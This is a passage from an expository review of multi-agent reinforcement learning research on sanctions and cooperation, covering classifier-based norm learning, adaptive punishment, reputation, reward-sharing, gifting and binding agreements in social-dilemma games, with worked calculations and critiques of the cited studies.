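Vinitsky and colleagues tested CNM in two worlds where agents have to agree on what to do as well as do their share. One of them, Allelopathic Harvest, comes from *Model-free conventions in multi-agent reinforcement learning with heterogeneous preferences* (2020), where 24 players tended 685 plants in five colours. The CNM version has 16 agents and 384 plants in red, green and blue. Plants of a given colour produce berries faster when there are more of them. Agents can replant unripe berries in another colour, but planting takes time they could spend eating.

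Each plant's chance of producing a berry at a given step is 0.0000025 times the number of plants of its colour. If agents eat berries as soon as they ripen, the whole map produces about 0.12 berries per step when the colours are evenly mixed and 0.37 when all the plants are the same colour. Most of this increase comes after one colour passes half of the plants. With half the plants in one colour and a quarter in each of the others, production is only about 12% higher than with an even mix.

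The agents disagree about which colour of berry to plant. Half of them get 2 points for a red berry and 1 for any other, while the other half get 2 for green and 1 for any other. This creates a start-up problem, because an agent that plants red while its neighbour plants green achieves nothing. The agents also face a free-rider problem, because each would rather eat while others plant.

An agent takes on the colour of the last berry it planted and may turn grey after eating, so most grey agents are free riders. This lets the classifier judge an agent's recent behaviour from a single image. At first, agents also replanted berries just to avoid looking like free riders. Vinitsky and colleagues stopped this by making agents less likely to turn grey as one colour came to dominate the map.

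The second world is a version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution. Apples grow well if agents concentrate on cleaning one kind, and not at all if they clean both equally. Agents again change colour to show which kind they last cleaned, and turn grey after eating 21 apples without cleaning. The growth formula printed in the appendix must contain an error, since it gives nearly identical growth rates whatever the agents clean.

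Vinitsky and colleagues did 20 training runs in Allelopathic Harvest and ten in Clean Up. For comparison, they trained the same learners without CNM but still let them use the beam. In Allelopathic Harvest with CNM, the most common colour made up more than 50% of the plants on average, and the collective return was higher than without it. In Clean Up, CNM groups concentrated more on one kind of pollution and also earned a higher collective return.

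CNM achieved this without reducing the number of zaps, which was about the same with and without CNM in Allelopathic Harvest and higher with CNM in Clean Up. Ordinary learners also zap one another, often to get rid of a competitor for food. With CNM, agents in Allelopathic Harvest were more likely to hit grey agents, or agents that had planted the second most common colour, than agents that had planted the dominant one. An agent could therefore reduce its punishment by planting the dominant colour too.

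### Settling on a berry nobody prefers

Individual runs varied widely around the averages. Some groups planted almost entirely one colour, while others stayed close to an even mix. One group fell back into complete free riding late in training. Several groups settled on blue, which is no agent's favourite. Vinitsky and colleagues explain that if agents happen to plant a lot of blue early on and punish free riders, the classifiers learn to treat planting blue as acceptable.

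A group that settles on blue earns about a third less than it could, but probably much more than it would without agreeing on a colour. If all the plants are blue, the group earns about 0.37 points per step, compared with 0.55 if all the plants are red and agents share the berries equally. An evenly mixed map would bring at most 0.20, even if each agent ate its favourite colour whenever possible.

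Changing a poor norm is difficult because an agent that plants red in a blue world turns red and attracts punishment. Half the agents prefer green and get 1 point for either a red or a blue berry, so they have little reason to want that change. Late in training, blue groups did drift slightly away from blue, which Vinitsky and colleagues suggest may be because no agent prefers it.

They regard this arbitrariness as realistic, since human norms can also be inefficient or unfair, but it is a defect for an engineer who wants a good outcome. They acknowledge that in some games CNM might produce only harmful or deeply unfair norms, and that enforcing even a good norm may not always be worth the effort.

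### Why the classifier has to stop learning

Vinitsky and colleagues stopped training the classifier partway through each run, after 50 million steps in Clean Up. For Allelopathic Harvest, the main text gives the same figure, but the appendix gives 100 million. They chose the stopping point by letting the classifier train throughout a run and finding when its balanced accuracy passed 0.9. Balanced accuracy is the average of the classifier's accuracy on zaps and its accuracy on opportunities without a zap, so a classifier that never predicted a zap would score 0.5.

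The classifier's training has to stop because once the norm works and agents give up free riding, new data contains no examples of free riders being punished. A neural network that keeps training on such data may forget what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Agents would then no longer receive a bonus for punishing free riders, and free riding could return.

Another possible explanation is that the classifier learns from occasional zaps that the group punishes cooperation. When nearly everyone cooperates, agents still zap each other at random or to compete for food, and they mostly hit cooperators. Averaging the loss separately for zaps and peaceful encounters makes the classifier more likely to learn this, because a few zaps then count as much as all the peaceful encounters combined.

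When Vinitsky and colleagues let the classifier keep learning in Clean Up, the collective return rose sharply early in training and then quickly fell. They could not determine why. Agents can still change whom they punish after the classifier stops learning, but in Allelopathic Harvest its predictions remained fairly accurate for the rest of training. Stopping the learning also means that a group can't revise its classifiers if conditions change or the norm turns out to be bad.

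In one of two further Clean Up tests, also with ten runs each, agents learned only from sanctions they had observed themselves. They earned more than ordinary learners but less than agents with the full public record. Each classifier had far fewer training examples, so it probably learned the norm less accurately.

The other test lowered the bonus from 1.0 to 0.9 and the penalty from 2.0 to 0.9. An apple is worth 1, so an agent could now gain overall by zapping a cooperator if this won it an extra apple. Returns fell slightly but stayed above those of ordinary learners. Because the bonus hardly changed, the experiment mainly tested a smaller penalty. It did not test removing the penalty or making the bonus much larger than the rewards from food.

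### Practice on a pointless rule

In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) found that enforcing an arbitrary norm can help a group learn. Eight agents at a time forage for plentiful berries worth 4 points each. One kind is poisonous. A hundred steps after an agent eats it, other berries become worth only 1 point to that agent. Agents don't compete for food, so there is no social dilemma. The task is hard because the harm comes too late for a learner to connect it with the berry.

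Some populations had no rules. Others had a rule under which an agent that ate a poisonous berry received a mark that only the other agents could see. A third set had this rule and a pointless one, under which agents also received a mark for eating a certain harmless berry. Agents could punish one another with a beam, and the environment rewarded them for hitting a marked agent.

| Target | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Group's total |
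|---|---|---|---|
| Marked | +15 | −35 | −20 |
| Unmarked | −20 | −35 | −55 |

Without rules, agents never learned to avoid the poison. With the useful rule they did, and the group earned more even after the losses from punishment. Populations that also had the pointless rule did even better in the middle of training. When Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods, this advantage was significant in the fourth, fifth and sixth, though the result for the sixth was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. By the end, the difference was not significant.

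Köster and colleagues explain this by the order in which agents learn skills. Agents have to learn to punish effectively before others have a reason to obey. Chasing and hitting a marked agent takes the same skill whichever berry it ate, so a second rule gives agents more practice at punishing. Obeying is more specific, because agents must learn to recognize each forbidden berry.

They tested this by placing trained agents alone in an empty room with a single object. Agents from populations with both rules were quicker to zap a marked agent and more reluctant to eat the poisonous berry than agents trained with only the useful rule. This is good evidence because the experimenters chose which populations got the extra rule. Comparisons within each condition are weaker evidence. Among the 15 populations with only the useful rule, those that punished more early on tended to spend less time poisoned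 later (a correlation of −0.79). Among those with both rules, the correlation was −0.39, which could easily be due to chance.

The environment determined the rules and supplied the reward for enforcing them, so the experiment shows how agents learn to enforce norms but not where norms come from. It also gives limited support for the arbitrary norms of CNM groups. The pointless rule in the experiment helped because it existed alongside a useful one, whereas a CNM group that has settled on blue berries has only one norm, which takes the place of a better one.

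### Choosing norms by what they earn

CNM groups settle on poor norms because they have no way to compare norms. *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning* (Yaman, Leibo and colleagues, 2022) adds such a comparison. Each agent chooses a role, and a table shared by the group sets how much an agent in one role must give to, or take from, a neighbour in another. The agents have no classifier and don't choose whether to punish. Sanctions transfer reward between agents, so they don't reduce the group's total.

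A hundred agents live on a ten-by-ten grid and interact with their eight nearest neighbours. In one game, they can be hunters, foragers, cleaners or soldiers. Hunting brings the highest reward, but only if enough neighbours also hunt. Cleaners and soldiers get no direct reward, but they protect those around them from waste and attacks. Agents learn by trial and error which role brings them the most reward. Without sanctions, they all become foragers.

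An outer process improves the table of payments. It starts with random values, makes a small change, lets the agents learn their roles again, and keeps the change if the group's score improves. The score is the average payoff minus a small penalty for each rule in the table. In one environment where waste built up, the process arrived at two rules: hunters take 1.45 from foragers and give 0.60 to cleaners. The first makes hunting more attractive than foraging, and the second gives agents a reason to clean.

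Groups with these norms, which aim payments at particular roles, came closest to the payoffs that Yaman and colleagues obtained by assigning the roles directly. They did better than groups of altruistic agents, which learned from their neighbours' average payoff or from an equal mixture of that average and their own payoff.

The method was less reliable in a grazing game where herders could exhaust the pasture. When Yaman and colleagues penalized complicated tables, only four of 30 runs produced a successful norm in one environment, and seven of 30 in another. The approach also requires much more control than CNM, because something has to measure the group's payoff, test each proposed norm over many rounds of learning, and make every agent carry it out. Yaman and colleagues point out that compulsory sanctions can make a group learn any behaviour. Their method produces useful behaviour because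 the outer process keeps only the norms that give the group a high payoff.

### When agents punish everything

The most serious failure reported for CNM was in the two-player Coin Game. Tang and colleagues found that both CNM agents ended up punishing every action. They earned the added reward for punishment but never learned to collect coins, so the collective return was very low. Ordinary selfish learners continued to collect coins.

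The result comes from five training runs. Tang and colleagues used CNM as a baseline for a rival method in which agents adjust their punishment according to its effects. They cite Yaman and colleagues as the source of CNM, but the method they describe, which rewards agents for punishing in line with group consensus, matches Vinitsky and colleagues' design. Tang and colleagues don't give the bonus, the penalty or the point at which the classifier stopped learning. The failure may therefore be specific to their version, but the reward formula readily explains how it could happen.

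The formula rewards an agent each time it punishes, whether or not the punishment improves anyone's behaviour. On the Coin Game's five-by-five grid, two random squares are about three steps apart, so even an agent with no competition would collect only about one point every three steps. If an agent can punish at every step, and punishing takes up a turn as it does in Vinitsky and colleagues' worlds, then punishing earns more than collecting coins when the bonus, minus any points the agent loses by punishing, is above about a third of a point. The bonus of 1.0 that they used in Clean Up would be more than enough.

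In the Coin Game, Tang and colleagues deducted 1.1 from an agent's reward for punishing. If this deduction applied to their CNM agents, punishing could increase an agent's reward only with a bonus above 1.1, more than a coin is worth. If punishing did not take up a turn, an agent could have collected coins as well, so the added reward must have interfered with learning in some other way, perhaps by outweighing the much rarer rewards from coins.

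The penalty should have prevented indiscriminate punishment. Suppose the classifier predicts disapproval in a fraction q of situations. Ignoring costs, an agent that punishes in all of them earns an average added reward of

qα − (1 − q)β.

When β is twice α, as in Vinitsky and colleagues' main experiments, this is negative unless q is above two-thirds. When β and α are equal, the threshold is one-half. Early in training, an agent that punishes at random should therefore learn to be more selective.

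But q can change, because the classifier learns from the same punishments that the penalty is meant to limit. If agents punish in more situations, the classifier predicts disapproval in more situations, and the penalty applies less often. Once the classifier predicts disapproval everywhere, the penalty never applies, so increasing β has no effect. The classifier is then perfectly accurate, so measuring its accuracy would not reveal the failure. Stopping its training at that point would make the failure permanent.

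With two agents, each supplies half of the record its own classifier learns from, so it can largely create the consensus it is rewarded for following. In Allelopathic Harvest, each agent supplies about one-sixteenth of the record. Vinitsky and colleagues' environments also limit how often agents can earn rewards for punishing, because the beam needs time to recharge, the target has to be within range, and a second hit temporarily removes the target.

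Köster and colleagues' rules limit the reward more directly. An agent that hits an unmarked agent always loses 20 points, however often others do the same. A successful punishment removes the target's mark, so agents can earn only one reward per violation.

In the other three simulated worlds that Tang and colleagues tested, CNM agents remained as uncooperative as ordinary learners but did not collapse in this way. Agents trained with another method that rewards punishment, in which they penalize actions they have correctly predicted, earned less than ordinary learners in all three. Tang and colleagues blame the added reward for distracting those agents from the task.

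## Punishment that agents learn from its consequences

CNM gives an agent extra reward for punishing even if the punishment achieves nothing. Agents could instead learn from the consequences of punishing, but then they face the second-order free-rider problem. Punishing lowers the punisher's own reward, so each agent gains by leaving it to others.

In one version of the five-player public goods game, a fine takes 0.2 from its target and 0.1 from the agent that imposes it. If the other four agents contribute half the time, an agent that fines every free rider loses 0.2 per round on average. Fining could still be worthwhile, because a free rider that starts contributing brings every other agent 0.6 per round, six times what an agent loses by imposing one fine. But free riders change slowly, as they learn, and an independent learner treats them as part of the environment. Its reward drops as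 soon as it imposes a fine, and it has little chance of connecting the later gain with the fine.

Dong, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, worked out the effect on policy-gradient learners. If it costs k to punish one free rider, the reward slope for contributing and punishing is lower than the slope for contributing alone by

k × (the sum of the other agents' probabilities of free riding).

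As long as anyone might free ride, learners shift from punishing to only contributing, which makes free riding profitable again. If nobody free rides, punishers and those who only contribute earn the same payoff, so punishing has no advantage. In an example with ten agents, a cost of 0.35 and a fine of 2, cooperation collapsed from every starting point.

When punishers also fined contributors that did not punish, cooperation became stable near full punishment. Dong and colleagues preferred another remedy, homophily, a tendency to resemble similar others. In their versions of Clean Up and Harvest, agents could reward or penalize one another by giving up a tenth of the incentive's value. An extra training term pushed each agent to give the same incentives as agents that behaved like it in the environment. Groups learned stable cooperation in about 5 million steps. In one group of five, three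 agents ate apples and rewarded the two that cleaned.

Without the homophily term, incentives and cooperation rose and fell together. With an earlier method, from *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), three agents quickly learned to cooperate in Clean Up, but larger groups did worse. However, homophily pulls agents towards what the majority of similar agents do, so if most contributors don't punish, it discourages the rest from punishing too.

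### Direct and third-party punishment

Reputation might also make punishment worthwhile, if agents prefer partners that punish free riders. Dasgupta and Musolesi (2025, first posted in 2023) tested this in *Investigating the impact of direct punishment on the emergence of cooperation*, with five agents playing a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They ran each experiment 20 times, with 2,000 episodes of ten rounds per run.

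After each round, the two players decide whether to punish each other (direct punishment), or randomly chosen outsiders decide whether to punish them (third-party punishment). Some populations use both. With partner selection, each agent chooses its partner for the next episode based on everyone's public reputation. Cooperating raises an agent's reputation by 1 and defecting lowers it by 1. Punishing a defector, which Dasgupta and Musolesi call "just punishment", raises it by 2, while punishing a cooperator lowers it by 3.

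Punishing always reduces the punisher's reward by 10 and the target's by 3, but the environment adds a bonus for just punishment. The experiments used bonuses of 7 and 12.

| Punishment | Punisher's reward | Target's reward | Group's total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just, bonus of 7 | −3 | −3 | −6 |
| Just, bonus of 12 | +2 | −3 | −1 |
| Unjust | −10 | −3 | −13 |

With the smaller bonus for punishing, no population learned to punish, and cooperation failed even where agents could choose partners by reputation. With the larger bonus, all six combinations of mechanisms led to cooperation, which suggests that rewarding punishers, rather than reputation, solved the second-order problem here.

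The way the agents learn may have contributed to that failure. The network that decides whether to punish receives only the last actions of the two players it is judging. Any benefit from a better reputation comes in a later episode, and nothing in the network's input connects that benefit with the punishment. But when Dasgupta and Musolesi added reputations to the input, the populations moved towards defection.

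The remaining results all use the bonus of 12.

| Type of punishment | Final cooperation | Final total reward | Unjust punishment at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Lowest | Highest | Almost none |
| Third-party | Higher | Lower | Some |
| Both | Highest | Lowest | Some |

With direct punishment, agents often punished cooperators until about episode 140, which discouraged cooperation. They then learned that punishing defectors increased their own rewards, and by about episode 265 nearly all their punishment was directed at defectors. Cooperation rose rapidly around episode 350. As defectors became rare, so did punishment, and the few that remained were under too little pressure to change. With partner selection, about 10% of the population still defected at the end.

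Under third-party punishment, a larger share of early punishment was just, and cooperation spread sooner. Dasgupta and Musolesi suggest that cooperation spread too soon for agents to see enough examples of just punishment being profitable, so some kept punishing cooperators. Each such mistake loses the group 13 points, which is why the populations that cooperated the most did not earn the most. Populations with both kinds of punishment had twice as many chances to make this mistake.

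The total reward appears to include the bonuses, which makes punishment look better. Without them, a just punishment would reduce the group's reward as much as an unjust one. Populations with direct punishment would probably still have the highest total reward, because they punished least.

In populations with direct punishment, partner selection somewhat raised cooperation and smoothed out cycles in which free riding and punishment alternated. In populations with third-party punishment, it slightly slowed the spread of cooperation. When agents could choose partners, those in every population learned to choose cooperators almost all the time. Without punishment or partner selection, all agents ended up defecting, even with reputation and memory of the last round. The main results changed little in populations of up to 30.

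These agents learned to punish from the consequences of punishing, but the designers set those consequences. The environment's rules define which punishments are just and reward agents for them, much as in Köster and colleagues' berry world.

### Fines that the punisher keeps

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) points out that ordinary peer punishment reduces the group's total reward twice, because both the punisher and its target lose and nobody receives what they lose. *Learning to Penalize Other Learning Agents* (Schmid, Belzner and Linnhoff-Popien, 2021) avoids this by giving the fine to the punisher. When each agent chooses its own move, it may also name a move by its partner that it wants to penalize. If the partner makes that move, the fine passes from the partner to the agent. If the partner makes a different move, the agent loses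 nothing for guessing wrong.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 1 each and two defectors get 0 each. If only one agent defects, it gets 1.5 and the cooperator gets −0.5. The best fine they found was 2. If both agents name defection, this fine leaves an agent that defects against a cooperator with −0.5, less than the 1 it would get by cooperating. Q-learners settled on full cooperation after about 500 of 4,000 rounds.

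The incentives don't keep both agents cooperating, however. Once both cooperate, naming defection earns nothing, while naming cooperation earns 2 every round. If both switch to naming cooperation, cooperating becomes the worse choice and they should defect, after which naming defection earns a reward again. In the only equilibrium of a single round, each agent cooperates half the time. Schmid and colleagues also found cycles of this kind, and suggest that learners nevertheless settled on cooperation because they tried random actions less and less often.

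The same weakness appears in their public goods game, where agents meet in random pairs to penalize each other. Cooperation exceeded 90% in groups of 32, 64 and 128 agents, but failed to stabilize without penalties. With 64 agents and a fine of 160, about 50 agents cooperated and chose to penalize defectors. Another ten cooperators and the four defectors chose to penalize cooperators. With this split, an agent earns roughly 150 per round by choosing to penalize cooperators and 10 by choosing to penalize defectors. Most of the group would therefore gain by switching to penalizing cooperators, and cooperation apparently lasts because they don't discover this.

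An agent that only has to guess correctly has no incentive to consider whether the act it penalizes does any harm. Agents using this method also earned less than ordinary learners in three of Tang and colleagues' worlds.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) ties the transfer to harm instead. An agent that does at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the reported one, and a negative reply moves that amount from the agent to the neighbour. If one agent in the prisoner's dilemma above defects and gets 1.5 while its partner has been averaging −0.5, the transfer is 2, so the defector ends up with −0.5 and the cooperator with 1.5. Cooperating is then better whatever the partner does. Nobody has to choose the size of a fine, but the agents must report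 their rewards honestly.

### Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation

Tang and colleagues' own method, Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation (APC), also starts from harm and gives agents no reward for punishing. Each agent deals with each partner in three steps.

1. A network learns which of the partner's possible actions would leave the agent with the least reward, given what the agent sees and what everyone else does. It assigns each action a probability, and harmful actions get higher ones. With m possible actions, any action with a probability above 1/m counts as a defection.
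2. The fine depends on severity. The most harmful action brings the full fine, and a lesser defection brings a fraction equal to its probability divided by the highest one. The punisher's cost shrinks in proportion.
3. The agent punishes a defection with a probability that starts at 1. APC divides time into windows and checks after each one whether the partner's defections have become less frequent. The probability of punishing is one minus the share of past windows in which punishment failed to reduce them.

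Training also rewards the network for spreading probability across actions, so that it doesn't put it all on one. Tang and colleagues finish training the network before the agent learns how to act, then keep it fixed.

In the public goods game, a partner that keeps its unit deprives the agent of 0.6, so the network learns to treat keeping as defection. When Tang and colleagues allowed partial contributions, agents that kept everything received the full fine, those that contributed 0.1 received 79% of it, those that contributed 0.2 received 70%, and full contributors were not fined.

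Unlike a CNM agent, an APC agent needs no record of what the group punishes, so it can't pick up a bad convention from others. But it judges actions only by their harm to itself, so it would also treat an action that harms it but helps the group as a defection.

Tang and colleagues tested APC in four simulated worlds, with five training runs for each result. Besides the Coin Game, they used these three:

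- In the snowdrift game, clearing a pile of snow gives 6 points to each of four agents and costs the one that clears it 4.
- In the stag hunt, four agents can catch hares alone for 1 point each or hunt stags together for 10 shared points.
- In the foraging world, twelve agents collect berries worth 3 points. Some of them can also take forbidden berries worth 4, which permanently reduces the value of ordinary berries to 1.

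The table gives the collective return for full APC and for two reduced versions, one with a random network in place of the trained one and one that keeps the probability of punishing a defection at 1.

| World | Full APC | Random network | Probability fixed at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin Game | 24.63 | 0.01 | 24.62 |
| Snowdrift | 119.62 | 31.80 | 119.46 |
| Stag hunt | 18.96 | 0.01 | 18.96 |
| Foraging | 439.28 | 60.65 | 438.76 |

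APC agents learned to leave each other's coins alone, clear nearly all the snow, hunt stags and avoid the forbidden berries. A method in which agents learn to mix their rewards also solved the Coin Game and the snowdrift game, but more slowly. It did worse than ordinary learners in the foraging world.

Nearly all of APC's success depends on the trained network. In the Coin Game, the version with a random network scored about the same as two agents that pick up every coin, a low score because half of the coins then take 2 points from the other player. The adaptive probability changed the return by less than 0.2% in every world, because APC agents reform when other APC agents punish them, which leaves little futile punishment to avoid.

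These returns leave out fines and the cost of imposing them. The omission matters little once agents have stopped defecting, but it hides how much reward the group loses to punishment while they are still learning.

Tang and colleagues paired an APC agent with one that always defects, in both the public goods game and the stag hunt. The APC agent punished its partner often at first and then less and less, while a version with a fixed probability of punishing kept punishing at a high rate. From the start, the APC agent rarely punished a partner that always cooperated. Partners trained with PPO, a standard learning method, cooperated more over time, and the APC agent punished them less as they did.

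Against a partner that defects at a constant rate, the formula gives punishment probabilities of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on from the third window onwards. Over the first 100 windows, the agent would impose only about seven windows' worth of punishment. This limits the agent's losses but leaves nearly all of the partner's defections unpunished.

### What the proof leaves out

Tang and colleagues' proof that APC agents learn to contribute in the public goods game requires the fine δ to exceed 0.1, because the gain from contributing is 4δ − 0.4. The cost of punishing others doesn't affect this gain, since the proof subtracts the same expected cost from the reward for contributing and the reward for keeping. This is valid for APC because the algorithm imposes the fines whether or not the agent itself contributes, and the agent's policy determines only whether it contributes.

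If only contributors punished, the cost would no longer cancel, because an agent could avoid it by free riding. Let c be the cost of imposing a fine, and suppose each of the others contributes with probability q. Contributing would then be better only if

q > (0.1 + c)/(δ + c).

Tang and colleagues set both the fine and its cost to 0.7 in this game. With those values, contributing would be worthwhile only if the others contributed more than 57% of the time. Learners that started at 50% would learn to free ride, even though the fine is seven times the threshold in the proof.

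In *Emergence of cooperation under punishment*, Zhao, Zheng and colleagues (2024) simulated 10,000 Q-learners on a grid playing a prisoner's dilemma with their neighbours. Only cooperators punished defecting neighbours, with a probability of 0.2. Without punishment, 47% of the agents cooperated. When punishers lost little by punishing, cooperation rose steadily with the size of the penalty. When they lost 0.4, cooperation died out in runs with penalties of 0.60 to 0.62 but reached a high level in runs with 0.63 to 0.65. Weak punishment therefore led to less cooperation than no punishment when punishers lost a lot, because agents learned to defect to avoid having to punish.

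The proof also assumes that agents punish every defection. With a fine of 0.2, the incentive to contribute disappears if the probability of punishing falls to one half, which can happen if free riders are slow to start contributing.

Tang and colleagues' experiments mostly agree with the proof, but cost mattered when the fine was low. At a fine of 0.3 or more, agents cooperated fully at every cost up to 1.4, the highest tested. At a fine of 0.2, they cooperated fully only when the cost was 0.4 or less. Tang and colleagues explain that this fine was too weak a deterrent and that the high cost made cooperation harder to learn.

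Noise in the rewards could produce this pattern. Each free rider lowers an APC agent's reward by 0.6, plus the cost c of punishing it. If the other four agents contribute half the time, their choices give its reward a standard deviation of 0.6 + c. With a fine of 0.2, the agents cooperated at a cost of 0.4, where this standard deviation is 2.5 times the gain from contributing, but not at 0.5, where it is 2.75 times the gain. With a fine of 0.3, the ratio reaches 2.5 only at a cost of 1.4.

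APC therefore avoids the second-order problem by not letting the learner decide whether to punish. An agent whose owner switched off its punishment would no longer give up reward to punish others, and would still benefit from the punishment other agents carry out. When Tang and colleagues gave ordinary learners the option to punish, those agents did not learn to punish effectively in any of the four worlds.

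## What each design assumes about the environment

Punishing agents keep a group cooperating only while their owners leave the punishment switched on. The other designs also depend on conditions that agents can't create by learning. Agents may need to know one another's rewards, or to recognize a partner they have met before. A researcher who runs every agent in one simulation can easily provide all of these conditions. They are much harder to arrange when the agents belong to different people and keep learning after release.

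| Design | What agents observe | Who supplies it | What the designer must control | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altruism | The group's mean reward, on a common scale, throughout training | The other agents or a simulator | The reward each agent learns from | Agents become selfish, or those with the largest numbers count for too much |
| Reputation reward | An agent's own contribution and the group's average | A meter that the designer builds | The agents' rewards and the definition of a contribution | Agents contribute less |
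| Public reputation | The partner's label, and preferably the agent's own | A central observer or gossip | Lasting identities and usually the assessment rule, but not the rewards | A good label brings no help later, so selfish agents stop earning one |
| Imitated punishment | Sanctions, and the scenes in which agents gave or withheld them | A shared database or each agent's own view | The agents' rewards and the list of acts that count as sanctions | Agents learn the norm less accurately or can't recognize offenders |

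### Adding up rewards

An altruistic agent learns partly from the mean of everyone's rewards, so those rewards have to be in the same units. A selfish learner doesn't need this, because its best policy stays the same if its owner multiplies all its rewards by ten, perhaps to speed up training.

In a group of altruists, the same change can create a free rider. Suppose one of the five agents in the public goods game has its rewards multiplied by ten, and all five learn from the group mean (w = 1). When that agent contributes, its own reward falls by 4 instead of 0.4, and the other four gain 0.6 each, so the mean falls by 0.32. The agent therefore learns to keep its unit, as it would with any factor above six, while the other four still learn to contribute. In the game's original units, it earns 3.4 per round and the others earn 2.4 each.

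Altruistic agents also need access to one another's rewards while they are learning. Vinitsky and colleagues note that most decentralized methods that reliably solve social dilemmas require agents to see one another's rewards in real time or to redistribute them. Once training ends, an altruistic agent can act without this information, so a designer can train a whole group in a simulator and release it with fixed policies. Agents that go on learning after release still need to receive one another's rewards.

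### Counting contributions

A reputation reward requires a measure of what agents contribute instead of what they earn. In Clean Up, McKee and colleagues gave each agent smoothed figures for its own cleaning and its peers' cleaning, so it had this information even when it couldn't see the river. The only information about peers that the added reward requires is the group's average, and a meter that measured all the cleaning in the river could supply that without identifying anyone. The figures have to be accurate, since agents cleaned less when the figures were noisy.

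Lasting identities matter more when partners act on a reputation. In the donation game, an agent keeps 1 unit of payoff each time it refuses to help. If newcomers start with a good label and taking a new name reduces an agent's payoff by less than 1, the agent does best by refusing everyone and changing its name after each refusal.

Someone also has to decide which behavior counts toward reputation. In the version of Clean Up with two kinds of pollution, if reputation counted all cleaning alike, agents could clean both kinds equally and avoid every penalty but have no apples to eat.

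### Recognizing a sanction

Imitated punishment requires an act that all agents recognize as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues give the example of a car horn. Drivers honk to warn of danger as well as to scold, and a simple record would count both as disapproval. Vinitsky and colleagues accept some confusion because a honk can feel like a punishment even if the other driver meant only to warn.

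The punishing act must also lower the target's reward. A horn lowers a self-driving car's reward only if the car's designer subtracts reward for each honk. The beam in Vinitsky and colleagues' environments is more dependable because an agent it freezes can't earn reward by eating.

Agents must also be able to tell who deserves a sanction. Vinitsky and colleagues compare this to meeting a child with chocolate on its face, whom you can blame for stealing a cookie without having seen the theft. In their worlds, agents' colours provide this kind of evidence. On a road, a car that cut someone off a minute ago looks like any other, so a classifier given only one image could not learn to punish it. The record would need to cover a longer period.

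### Keeping rewards private

Vinitsky and colleagues give three reasons for not making rewards public:

- Designers may want to change their agents' rewards without affecting everyone else's agents.
- They may have built the rewards from users' personal data, or regard them as trade secrets.
- People may share the world with the agents, and a person can't broadcast how rewarding each moment is.

The first reason is serious, because rescaling one agent's rewards, which is harmless for a selfish learner, changed what the whole group learned. But imitated punishment doesn't fully avoid this problem, because an owner who is free to change an agent's reward can also make the agent indifferent to honking.

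The second reason is weaker for altruistic agents, which need only the group's mean reward. A trusted intermediary could publish the mean and keep the individual rewards secret. With only two agents, however, each could work out the other's reward from the mean and its own. The mean is also not enough for guilt and envy, which require every agent's reward separately.

Keeping rewards secret also achieves little where agents can work them out. If an agent in the public goods game contributes and receives 2.4, it can infer that four agents contributed and that the group earned 13, and so calculate the mean. In Clean Up, an agent could count the apples that others eat, but only within its view. In Allelopathic Harvest, the berry-planting world, a red berry is worth 2 to some agents and 1 to others, so even an agent that saw every berry eaten would be uncertain of the others' rewards. The reward-sharing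 agent LASE avoids this uncertainty by estimating how a partner's action affects LASE's own reward.

The third reason is the hardest to overcome, because outside observers often can't measure what people care about. But people can take part in sanctioning. For example, human drivers and self-driving cars can honk at each other, and customers can leave one-star reviews.

However, a public record of sanctions has its own privacy problems. As Vinitsky and colleagues define it, each entry names both agents and shows the scene, and a group of 16 can produce up to 1,600 entries in 100 steps. For cars, they imagine dashboard cameras and microphones sending a record of every sanction to a shared database.

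Publishing sanctions keeps agents' rewards private but reveals where the agents go and what they do, which may well be more sensitive information for the owner of a private car. A designer could delete the names, since the classifier trains only on the scene and the decision, but the images would still show number plates, faces and places. Agents could instead learn only from sanctions they see themselves, though in Clean Up this reduced the benefit.

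### Gifts between selfish agents

Even with perfect information, a designer can't make other people's agents altruistic. In *Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting*, Wang, Beliaev and colleagues (2021) object that shaping rewards to make agents altruistic assumes a supervisor who can force them to care about one another. Willis and colleagues add that a self-interested agent may have no good reason to adopt such a reward.

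The objection that owners have no incentive to make their agents altruistic holds in the public goods game, where an owner who alone sets the altruism weight w to 0.6 makes the agent contribute and loses 0.4 every round. The objection is weaker in a stag hunt, because a single prosocial agent can lead its partner to hunt and earn more itself. It doesn't apply where one company runs every agent.

Gifting leaves the agents selfish but lets each one, along with its ordinary action, give away a fixed amount of reward, which the others share equally. In a single round, giving always leaves the giver worse off. Wang and colleagues use this to prove that when agents choose definite actions rather than probabilities, no equilibrium contains gifts, and the equilibria are otherwise the same as before. Gifting can therefore only help learners reach a good equilibrium that already exists. It can't solve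 a one-round public goods game, where free riding remains the only equilibrium.

Wang and colleagues tested gifting in a stag hunt where each agent gets 2 for hunting together and 1 for foraging. They ran each setting 1,024 times, with gifts of 10. When the payoff for hunting alone was −10, gifting raised the share of runs that ended in joint hunting from zero to 19.0%. At −6 the share rose from 8.6% to 21.4%, but at −2 it fell from 25.4% to 22.0%. At all three payoffs, about four in five runs with gifting did not end in joint hunting.

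Because the agents choose at the same moment, a forager receives the same gift as a hunter would. The gift therefore can't make hunting the better choice, although the paper says that early gifts reduce the risk of hunting alone. In the paper's mathematical analysis, where agents follow the exact gradient of their expected reward, the benefit must come from the reward an agent loses by giving. As an agent learns to stop giving, hunting and foraging both become more likely, and whichever is already more common gains most. An agent that starts out mostly hunting may therefore settle on hunting before the risk of hunting alone leads it to forage.

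Gifting works only where the designer can add a giving action to the environment. A gift of 10 is five times what an agent can earn in a round of this game, so agents would need some form of credit to give it.

### Binding agreements to share

A binding agreement can change the equilibrium itself. In Willis and colleagues' scheme, agents agree before the game that each will keep a share s of its earnings and divide the rest equally among the others. If the five agents in the public goods game agree to keep half, each gives one eighth of its earnings to each of the other four.

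- If all five contribute, each earns 3, gives away 1.5 and receives 1.5, so it ends with 3.
- If one keeps its unit, it earns 3.4 and gives away 1.7. The other four earn 2.4 each and give it an eighth of that, 1.2 in total. It ends with 2.9.

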